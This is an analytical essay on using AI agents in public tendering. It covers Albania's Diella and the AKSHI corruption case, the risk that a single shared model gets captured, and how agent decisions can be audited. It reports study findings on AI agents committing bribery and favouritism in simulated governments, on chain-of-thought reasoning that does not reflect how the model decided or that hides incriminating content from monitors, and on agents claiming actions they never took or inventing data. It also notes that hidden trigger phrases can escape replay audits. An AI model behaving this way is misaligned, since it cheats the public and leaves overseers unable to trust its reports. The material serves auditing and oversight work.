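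Prosecutors say officials declared some tenders secret without good reason, so that only firms with a security certificate could bid. One tender was for the Civil Aviation Authority, whose data wasn't classified. Officials also disqualified rivals that offered lower prices. One company, founded with capital of about €10, reported profits of 95.7 per cent of its revenue in its first four months. Prosecutors suspect it did no real work and existed to pass money to its owner.

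One businessman kept appealing against AKSHI's criteria and awards. In August 2025, men posing as investigators kidnapped and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors said the group forced rivals to drop complaints even when those complaints could have changed who won.

The case has moved slowly. A month after the house arrests, Koha reported that prosecutors had not yet formally charged the two officials. They had charged both by August 2026, when the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published an investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises its findings. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and seizure orders cover more than €40 million in property, vehicles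 and money. Two owners of technology companies also face charges, but nobody was under indictment at that point. Later that month, Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported the arrest of a businessman whom prosecutors had declared wanted in December.

These are accusations, and no court has convicted anyone. There is no evidence that anyone corrupted the model or that Diella had evaluated any tender. OCCRP reported that Diella's development wasn't among the suspect tenders. DW quotes an information technology specialist who called Diella "just a chatbot". Tirana Times reported that false stories about Diella also circulated online before the prosecutors announced their case, and that some could be traced to a Russian state television host.

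The case is still relevant because most of the alleged rigging happened before anyone compared the bids. If an official has required a needless certificate, even an honest evaluator can choose only among the firms that have it. The alleged scheme also depended on silencing the one person who kept checking. Whether a person or a machine makes the award, the right to complain doesn't protect a losing bidder who is kidnapped for using it.

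The government now plans to use Diella for the earlier steps too. Rama presented a new model for central procurement at an event on 17 November 2026 (Vizion Plus, *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). His speech is in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids. It will also pull each firm's documents from more than 40 public registers, but humans will still make the decisions. Rama said the government was ready to start building the system, so it isn't in use yet.

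Collecting documents directly from the registers would remove one opportunity for fraud, because no official would handle them. Price ceilings are harder to protect. According to the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, they are usually set by asking several firms what a job should cost and taking the average, but the same firms then bid. Suppose the job costs €100,000 and three firms quote €180,000, €200,000 and €220,000. The ceiling becomes €200,000, and a bid of €195,000 looks like a saving. An AI agent that averages the same quotes will set the same inflated ceiling. It would do better with a record of what other offices have paid, provided those offices didn't buy from the same group of firms.

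The promise is also more modest than in 2025, when Diella was to assess bids independently. In remarks published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama now says that the competent commission will make the final decision based on the information Diella provides. This at least gives the public somebody to hold responsible. But a commission that receives the documents, the ceiling and the evaluation from one system may have little left to decide. It may also defer to the system, as people who screened CVs with a biased AI adviser mostly did.

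In response to worries that somebody could manipulate the algorithms, Rama has said that every step will be open to audit and that anyone who objects will be able to have the process reviewed by hand. He also told a press conference, in remarks published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, that the World Bank had gone through 450 pages of technical specifications for the new system without objection. An outside review has some value, but it covers the design, and the people who run the system later will be able to change its instructions. DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. AKSHI will continue alongside a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which is recruiting specialists for the project. Who controls those two bodies will probably matter more to bidders than anything about the model.

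### One target instead of a thousand

Albania has also moved tenders from its ministries to a Central Purchasing Operator. One specialised buyer with one AI system may well be more competent than dozens of offices, but it changes the risk of corruption in a way that an average doesn't show.

Suppose a thousand officials each make an equal share of a country's awards, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the others. On average 20 of them are corrupt, so 2 per cent of awards are for sale. The standard deviation of that share is

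√(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.0044,

or about 0.4 percentage points. In almost every year, between 1 and 3 per cent of awards are corrupt.

Now let one shared model make all the awards, with the same 2 per cent chance that somebody has captured it. The average is still 2 per cent, but the standard deviation is

√(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14,

or 14 points. In 98 years out of 100 nothing is for sale, and in the other two everything is. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such year is 1 – 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent.

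If each corrupt award did the same harm, the two systems would be equally bad in the long run. But a country that can put up with a few overpriced roads every year may not recover so easily from a year in which one group wins every contract, because that group can then afford to buy newspapers and politicians. The twenty corrupt officials are also easier to find, since their awards look different from those of their 980 colleagues.

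The chance probably wouldn't stay at 2 per cent either. If one official's awards are worth €20,000 a year to a dishonest firm, the model's are worth €20 million. Klitgaard's corrupt official weighs the bribe against the chance of being caught and the penalty. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to losing €1 million. A chance of being caught of just over 2 per cent is then enough to outweigh a €20,000 bribe. But if the firm offers €2 million, a tenth of what the model's awards are worth to it, the person who controls the prompt gains even if they are certain to be caught.

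On the other hand, one AI model is easier to guard than a thousand officials. A government that spends €200 a year checking each official could instead spend €200,000 checking the model and the handful of people with access to it. The chance of capture could end up above or below 2 per cent depending on whether the government spends that money, and offices often adopt AI to save money.

The example also flatters the officials by treating them as independent. A minister can lean on all of them, and the alleged scheme at AKSHI involved the two people at the top. If the correlation between any two officials is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

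√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/1,000 + 0.999ρ)),

which is 4.4 points when ρ is 0.1. That is ten times the figure for independent officials, though still less than a third of the figure for the shared model.

A government could divide its awards among five separately controlled models. This cuts the standard deviation from 14 points to about 6, but raises the chance that somebody has captured at least one model from 2 to nearly 10 per cent. The models also have to be really separate. If five agencies each write their own prompt for the same supplier's model, they are all still exposed to whatever the supplier trained into it.

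### Simulated governments

Agents could instead check one another, as courts and auditors check ministries. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested how AI agents behave in such arrangements. They gave agents the roles of institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank, and let them interact. The simulation program itself introduced no corruption.

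The runs used three kinds of government. The government labelled "communist" concentrated power in the executive. The "socialist" government had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations, and the "federal" government had separate branches modelled on the American system. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked the transcripts for abuses of power for private benefit. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one case of core corruption, such as bribery, theft or favouritism, and the figure for severe cases is in brackets.

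| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75 (50) | 30 (10) | 42 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 (10) | 0 (0) | 60 (40) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70 (60) | 50 (30) | 60 (50) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 (70) | 80 (80) | 70 (70) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 (80) | 80 (50) | 100 (100) |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt nearly every time. If that were right, an office could worry less about who supplies its model and more about how the office is organised.

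The table supports this for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average core corruption ranges from 15 per cent in the socialist government to 51 per cent in the federal one, a gap of 36 points, while the two models differ by 26 points. But adding the two smallest Qwen models, which also stay below 100 per cent, reverses the result, because the gap between governments shrinks to 21 points and the gap between models grows to 57.

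There were also only 8 to 12 runs for each combination. GPT-5-mini was corrupt in 6 of 8 communist runs and 3 of 10 socialist ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in seven. Claude was corrupt in 6 of 10 federal runs and none of 10 socialist ones, which is much less likely to be chance. That result is odd, since the federal government has a separate audit office and the most formal checks. But it also has more agents, 28 against 23, which may mean more opportunities for corruption. The three governments differ in too many ways to tell which feature helped.

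The AI judge is another weakness. On 200 transcript segments, people agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's corruption flags, and it caught 74 per cent of the segments people considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. That holds for single segments, but a whole run counts as corrupt if any segment in it qualifies. The study has 28,112 segments, or about 156 for each of the 180 runs in the table. If the judge wrongly flagged one in a thousand innocent segments, it would flag 14 per cent of entirely innocent runs, and at one in a hundred it would flag 79 per cent. The judge's true error rate at the stricter threshold used for the table is unknown, so the differences between the cells are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

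The researchers suggest that Qwen3.5-4B did so badly because a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure. That explanation doesn't fit well with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable and had the lowest rates in the table. Differences in how the companies trained their models seem a more likely cause. If so, the choice of supplier matters a good deal. The researchers also report that light safeguards, such as a charter forbidding bribes, helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures. They give no separate figures for these safeguards.

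None of this tests capture, because no person tried to take control of the agents. In a closer experiment, someone in charge would secretly instruct one agent to favour a firm, and researchers would count how often another agent noticed and reported it. Detecting a 20-point difference in the reporting rate between two structures would take about 100 runs of each. The researchers estimate that a run takes a few minutes, so a government could do this before giving such agents any real tenders.

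## Whether an AI agent's decisions can be audited

An official who favors a friend by adding a sentence to an agent's instructions, or by rerunning an evaluation until the friend wins, can get away with it as long as nobody outside the office can find out. An auditor might look for a record of what the office did, for faithful reasons (stated reasons that match what produced the decision), or for proof that the office treats like cases alike. An office can have a complete log of an award without knowing why the agent made it, and can show that the agent ignores bidders' names without being able to explain any of its scores.

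| | Lowest-bid rule | Official with discretion | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Published prices and times | What the official wrote down | Everything the model read and wrote, if the office keeps it |
| Reasons | The rule itself | The official's account, which may be false or mistaken | The model's account, which may be false or mistaken |
| Like treatment | Anyone can redo the comparison | Statistics on many past cases | Replays of the same case with one feature changed |

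### A record that someone can rerun

Software can store every document an agent read, every search it ran and every word it wrote, while a human panel's minutes contain only what somebody thought worth noting. But the log is of limited use unless the office also keeps the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces where an agent's behaviour can change from one run to the next. The model picks each token partly at random, and a different token may lead to a different search, which brings back different documents for the next step. The information the agent looks up can also change. If an agent looks up a bidder in a company register in June and an auditor repeats the search in August, the firm may have a new owner. The office therefore has to keep both the agent's query and the register's response.

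An operator can stop the software from picking tokens at random by having it always take the most likely one, but the output can still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with this setting and produced 80 different outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 and 4 and then 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. If it starts with 1,000 and adds 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. The chips that run a language model keep more digits but have the same problem. They process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which they add. A bid's score can therefore depend on how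 busy the server was. The differences are usually tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on one system altered its answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the load. An early version produced 1,000 identical outputs but took about 61.5 per cent longer, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Xin and colleagues' system takes only 4 to 17 per cent more time per token than ordinary operation, a delay most offices could accept.

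This works only while the hardware and software stay the same, and an office that rents a model over the internet controls neither. The office may not even know which model it is using. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a supplier could save money by running a smaller or compressed model under the same name, and the customer couldn't tell from the text.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates small rounding differences. The auditor needs a copy of the model and the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The auditor feeds the logged text through the model and compares each token with the one the model would have picked. If the text came from that model, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. If it came from a heavily compressed substitute, the check detects this almost every time within 300 tokens, which is less than a page. Anyone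 can run the check on a model whose weights are public, but checking a closed model requires the supplier's help.

A fixed random seed also makes it harder for an official to rerun an evaluation until a favored firm wins. But an official who can choose the seed can try ten and record only one that produces that result, so someone else has to draw the seed after the bids are in.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

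A matching rerun shows that the log is genuine, but not why the model preferred one bid. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text accurately reflected how the model reached its decision, an auditor could read it to look for favouritism.

Researchers test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful explanation would mention the remark. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

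Young ran similar tests on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a rate of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on a different test, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

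In Young's study, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An office that stores only the final justification therefore loses the working, which is the better evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This is less reassuring about favouritism, because a model does not need to write out its reasoning to give a familiar firm two extra points, though it may well need to when comparing fifty pages with twenty criteria.

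Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a more practical approach. If an explanation is faithful, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

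gain = (accuracy with explanation – accuracy without)/(1 – accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. A model's explanations of its own decisions improved predictions more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger, so its explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

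But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A losing bidder who received that sort of explanation would be arguing against a principle that hadn't decided the case.

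Explanations can also change from run to run on the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, so an auditor should collect several before relying on any of them.

Newer models won't necessarily be easier to audit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own scores for unfaithful thinking have improved in its more powerful models. The paper distinguishes three faults: a model may justify an answer it had already settled on, write text that doesn't reflect the computation behind it, or hide information in its choice of words. No single test catches all three, and no leading developer publishes results for all three, so an office can't look up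 how far to trust the reasons its model gives.

Officials, like AI agents, can give false or mistaken reasons for their decisions. A written justification from either is a starting point for an auditor's investigation, even where the law requires an office to provide one.

### Correct results by improper means

A log lets an auditor check whether the agent followed the procedure, which is a more modest goal than checking its reasons. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did this for three models that acted as customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop. The standard test for these tasks mainly measures the result, such as whether the right booking ended up in the database. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5 read each full transcript and check whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately,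 respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes involved at least one violation.

| Model and setting | Tasks with the right result (%) | Right result and no violation (%) | Successes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61 | 27 | 56 |
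| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on results alone, but below it when violations were also counted. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's agreement and then never carried it out. Mistral-Large-3 invented flight details and miscalculated refunds.

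GPT-5 judged its own transcripts along with the other models', which may have favoured its own results. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that it had marked as improper successes and agreed with about 94 to 95 per cent of its verdicts. They didn't check the successes it had passed, so it may have missed some violations. All three models date from 2025, and current ones may follow procedures better. Some of the violations were only wrong statements to a customer, but these still matter in a public office, because a claimant who is told of a condition that doesn't exist may give up a valid claim.

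An auditor who samples only awards or payments would find none of this. An auditor with full transcripts could find it, but would need an efficient way to read thousands of them. Code can check some conditions, such as whether the office disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but others require judgment, such as whether the conflict was "material". The first kind are rules and the second are standards, and it would help if a model could sort the conditions into these two kinds itself.

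In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) found that models are bad at distinguishing conditions that code can check from those that need judgment. Of 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable by code and Llama-3.1-70B classed 145. On the operating rules for an AI agent, all four models tested leaned towards saying that code was enough when the condition needed judgment. An automatic audit built on that advice would pass any file that mentioned a conflict of interest, even if nobody had considered whether the conflict was material. Another model supplied most of the answers the study treated as correct, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the disagreement between GPT-4o and Llama doesn't depend on those answers. People should sort the conditions before the audit begins.

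### Scoring the same bid twice

AI agents have their clearest advantage over officials when an auditor checks whether they treat like cases alike. Suppose an auditor suspects that an agent favours a firm called Northway. The auditor can take some old bids and have the agent score each one twice, once under Northway's name and once under an invented name. The name must change wherever it appears, including in references and lists of past projects, and everything else must stay the same.

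For each bid, the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average advantage of 2 points, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5²/2² = 49,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. About 50 pairs, or 100 runs of the agent, are therefore enough. An advantage of 2 points is worth finding. With 70 points for price and 30 for quality, it would let Northway charge about 3 per cent more than an equally good rival with the lowest price and still win.

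Without replays, the auditor would have to compare Northway's scores with other firms' scores on other bids. If scores for different bids have a standard deviation of 15 points, the same calculation for two separate groups gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15²/2² = 882

bids in each. Even then, Northway could say that it writes better bids.

Nobody can run this test on a person, as Kleinberg and colleagues noted of hiring managers. Researchers can send matched applications to many officials, but that measures their average bias and can't show whether a particular official is biased.

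The replay test works even if the model gives different outputs for identical inputs, because random variation averages out over the 50 pairs. But the test requires the version of the model that made the awards, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

A bigger weakness is that the test finds only influences that the auditor thinks to vary. If someone has made the agent add 20 points to any bid containing the phrase "seasonally adjusted drainage", and has told Northway about the phrase, swapping the names won't reveal it. The same problem arises with a model trained to favour a feature of one company's software.

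An audit can also miss a cue in the tender documents because the cue is rare. Suppose the agent favours Northway by 20 points, but only in tenders that mention a particular district, which are one in 200. A random sample of 50 tenders has a 22 per cent chance (1 – 0.995⁵⁰) of including any of these. If it includes one, that pair raises the average difference by only 0.4 points, which the auditor would attribute to random variation.

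The auditor can test more features, but the work grows quickly. With 30 features and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, one or two false alarms are likely even if the agent is fair. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, the auditor needs about 100 pairs per feature instead of 50. Mayne and colleagues also criticise tests that vary one feature at a time, because a model may respond to a combination. Thirty features make 435 combinations of two. If each feature is either present or absent, there are over a billion possible versions of a bid.

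An auditor could find the drainage phrase by reading the agent's instructions, unless a supplier had trained the preference into the model. In that case, the auditor would have to guess the phrase.

### What outsiders learned about the Veterans Affairs tool

A case from the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how much an outsider can learn from the instructions. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. By his second day he had written a tool to pick out contracts that Veterans Affairs could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all found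 the code flawed.

ProPublica's analysis of the prompts found that the tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The tool also relied on the model to find each contract's value, though public databases had the correct figures. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The prompts included an instruction to spare "direct patient care" but little explanation of what a hospital needs to provide it, so the model marked internet services for cancellation.

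The instructions also showed a bias that the list of contracts alone could not have proved. Every correction added after earlier mistakes dealt with cases where the tool had flagged too little.

The model's justifications were much less informative. For one contract, it filled in every field as "not found" but still labeled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. Someone who read only the justification might have thought the model had based it on the contract's contents.

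Nobody could tell from the code what people did with the list. Lavingia said no contract ended without human review, and the department said its staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, but couldn't establish how much the tool had influenced those decisions. Two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

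Openness also had a drawback when Lavingia published a version of the code himself in late March, as contractors who saw it wrote to ask how to keep their contracts. In a tender, bidders who could read an evaluator's instructions in advance would tailor their bids to them. An office could avoid this by giving the auditor a copy of the instructions before the deadline and publishing them after the award.

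### The access an auditor would need

To check a single award, an auditor would need the model version, the instructions and every change to them, the random seed, and everything the agent read, including search results. The log would also have to include discarded runs and a record of what officials did with the agent's ranking, the part missing at Veterans Affairs. To judge the agent's reasons, the auditor would need the model's full working as well as its final justification. To test for favouritism, the auditor would need to choose altered bids and run the same model on them without telling the office which bids they were.

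Suppliers will resist some of this. Davies and Bearman note that rivals could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, and that the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information. They would therefore give access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning under agreed terms with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Davies and Bearman also want outsiders to see relevant details of a model's design, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

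With all this access, an AI agent would be easier to audit than an official with discretion. Whether it would be easier to audit than a rule-bound office depends on which decision the auditor is checking. The award itself is still easier to audit when a rule decides it, because a losing bidder can check the result without trusting an auditor who has special access.

Even in a rule-bound office, officials write the specification and decide which bids are valid, and nobody can rerun their decisions with the firms' names swapped. If an agent did that work and an auditor had full access to it, the auditor could have it check the same bid under two names, or draft the specification again without the favoured firm's brochure in the file. The rule could still pick the winner by price, and the auditor could test the earlier steps, where tailoring and needless exclusions usually happen.

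## Bounded discretion: safeguards built into the decision

An office can use rigid rules to set who may compete, how far a judgment can change the result and what the record must contain, and let an AI agent judge the rest. If the judged part of a score can raise the price by only a few per cent, a bribe buys little, but the office may still be able to turn away a firm that did its last three jobs badly.

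The idea of bounded discretion is older than AI. The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that governments should abolish the discretion they don't need and confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its limits, mainly by making rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials use it within those limits, mainly through openness. Checking it means having someone else review the result. Davis wanted these controls set at "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances", not at the maximum.

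The sociologist Reiss (1970) complained in *Culp*, a review of Davis's book, that Davis never explained how to find that optimum. He also thought Davis had no evidence that the remedies would work, and had overlooked that rules create discretion of their own, since officials choose which to apply. The same complaints apply to AI safeguards, several of which are still supported more by argument than by evidence.

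### Confining: who may compete, and for how much

Under bounded discretion, fixed rules would decide which bids in a tender are valid before the agent scores any of them. In benefits, a table would set the minimum a claimant receives, and in hiring, an exam would produce the shortlist. An official who controlled the agent then couldn't use it to help an ineligible friend, and a firm could check why it was excluded. The drawback is that the best firm may lose because of an expired certificate. The safeguard fails if somebody tailors the conditions, as officials in Albania allegedly did by demanding a needless security certificate.

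Language models can check tender documents for conditions tailored to a particular bidder before a tender opens. Guangzhou's trading centre uses a system that runs 137 compliance checks on each document in three to five minutes, and the centre puts its accuracy at 95 per cent (陈, 2026, *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*). Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that a similar system in Hefei, another Chinese city, has examined about 36,000 documents since the start of 2025 and flagged 3,264 clauses. One of these clauses, in a wall repair tender, set a qualification requirement that the regulations generally prohibit for ordinary building work. The operators supplied these figures, which don't show how many tailored clauses the systems missed.

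Rules can also cap the points that depend on judgment. Under the scoring formula used earlier, a favoured bidder who gets all q judged points, against none for a rival, can charge up to w/(w – q) times the rival's price, where w is the number of points for price. Suppose a government will tolerate an overprice of at most 10 per cent. With w = 100 – q, the cap follows from

(100 – q)/(100 – 2q) = 1.1, which gives q = 10/1.2 = 8.3.

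So about 8.3 points in 100 can depend on judgment. The figure is 4.5 points with a tolerance of 5 per cent, and 14.3 points with one of 20 per cent.

The cap limits honest judgment just as much. With 8.3 judged points, a firm that earns full marks for quality can charge only 4.8 per cent more than a firm that earns half marks and still win. A bridge design that would last twenty years longer would then lose if it cost 6 per cent more. An office can recover some of this loss by giving points for facts that it can confirm and score by formula, such as days of delay on earlier contracts. But those points reduce the weight of price, which lowers the cap on judged points. If 20 points go to confirmed facts, the cap falls to 6.7.

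The support for capping is theoretical and comes mainly from Burguet and Che's model. Because a cap limits only the price, somebody still has to check that the bridge is sound.

### Structuring: how the agent reaches its answer

If an office publishes its criteria before anyone submits a bid, an official can't add a new one, such as experience with clay soils, after seeing who has applied. This protects mainly against favouritism, and gives a losing bidder something to compare the result with. Bidders will tailor their bids to the criteria, which is harmless if the criteria are factual but less so if they include qualities such as "innovation".

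Xinhua's *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (2026) describes a draft Chinese law that would require offices to publish their bidding plans, how they chose the winner and the main reasons for the choice. The draft also aims to stop offices from awarding contracts solely to the lowest bidder, so it would give officials more discretion while making them disclose more about how they use it.

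Published reasons are less useful if a model wrote them to fit a verdict it had already reached. An office can make them easier to test by requiring a separate finding on each criterion, with a reference to the page of the bid that supports it. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026), a report in the Zhejiang Daily, describes a system that Zhejiang province uses for water engineering tenders. More than 30 engineers spent about half a year turning their practice into over 2,000 review rules. Two engineers labelled each example independently, and a third settled disagreements. Each engineer saw only a random part of the scoring points, so that nobody knew the whole scheme. This makes it harder for one insider to build in a preference, but it takes a lot of expert time.

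On one river project, the Zhejiang system split the formal requirements into 122 checks per bid, with a reported accuracy of 99.9 per cent. The project drew 288 bidders, so there were 35,136 checks in total. If the accuracy figure applies to each check, about 35 results were wrong. A rejected firm could look for such an error if it received all 122 findings, but not if it was told only that its bid had been rejected.

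The system comments on technical proposals but does not mark them. Human experts do the scoring, and the software warns them when they stray from its assessment. In a pilot, their marks differed from the system's assessment by 5.1 per cent on average, down by more than three quarters. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, though Zhejiang's officials present it as a success. Large deviations are also used in supervising experts, so an expert who notices something the software missed has a reason to keep quiet. Zeng Zhen, the chief engineer of a provincial design institute, warns that the system may underrate new designs because they fall outside its historical data.

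Some decisions shouldn't be left to the agent. Davis wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", and an agent that can excuse a missing certificate has that power. A safer system would give the agent no way to record an excuse. It would report the certificate as missing, and a named official would decide whether to waive the requirement and publish any waiver before the award. A bidder who fooled the model then couldn't get an exception from it. This should be safer than the defence Roy and colleagues tested, which was to tell the model who may use the power. Waivers will take longer, and the official may grant them to friends, but outsiders can count them and would notice if one firm received five.

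The office should also freeze the model version, instructions and settings from before the bid deadline until the award. It can prove this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. The hash doesn't reveal the instructions, so bidders can't tailor their bids to them. Freezing protects against capture during the tender and lets an auditor rerun the same system. But if staff discover a fault halfway through, they have to accept it or restart the tender. Freezing also doesn't remove a rigged sentence that an official added earlier. The evidence for freezing is mostly indirect and comes from incidents such as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

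### Checking: people who decide again

One way to check an agent is to have people decide some of its cases afresh. After the agent has ranked the bids, a lottery picks one tender in ten, and a panel that hasn't seen the ranking makes its own. The draw has to come afterwards, or an insider could behave well in the tenders that the panel will see. If somebody has rigged 20 awards, the chance that the panel gets at least one of them is

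1 – 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

A panel that receives a rigged tender won't necessarily recognise it, because honest panels also disagree with each other. The panel's ranking is better treated as a reason for an audit than as proof of rigging. It also shouldn't hold up payment, because slow monitors raised prices in Punjab.

Hefei's experience suggests how much expert time re-deciding a sample of tenders would take. The AI system evaluated a lift contract in 15 minutes, whereas five experts would typically have needed three and a half hours. Re-deciding one such tender in ten would therefore take 1.75 expert-hours per tender, averaged over all tenders. Experts in Hefei have also reviewed 657 projects that the system monitored, and Xinhua reports that they unanimously adopted its findings in 91.17 per cent of them, leaving about 58 without unanimous support. The true rate of disagreement may be higher,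 since people who see a machine's answer first tend to follow it.

### Checking: models that watch models

A second model costs far less than a panel. Suppose each of two models misses a share m of manipulated bids, and their misses have correlation ρ. Both miss the same bid with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 – m).

If two models each miss 10 per cent of the cases they should catch and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 1 per cent of those cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 per cent, and if they always fail together, the second model adds nothing. Models from different suppliers share some weaknesses, such as a bias towards model-written prose, so an office has to measure the overlap on its own files before relying on the second model.

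How the models divide the work also matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both requirements was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445 per patient.

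The teams' programs generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The share was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at 3 points. A good result for one agent, or for a team on one task, therefore doesn't show that a team will do well on another task.

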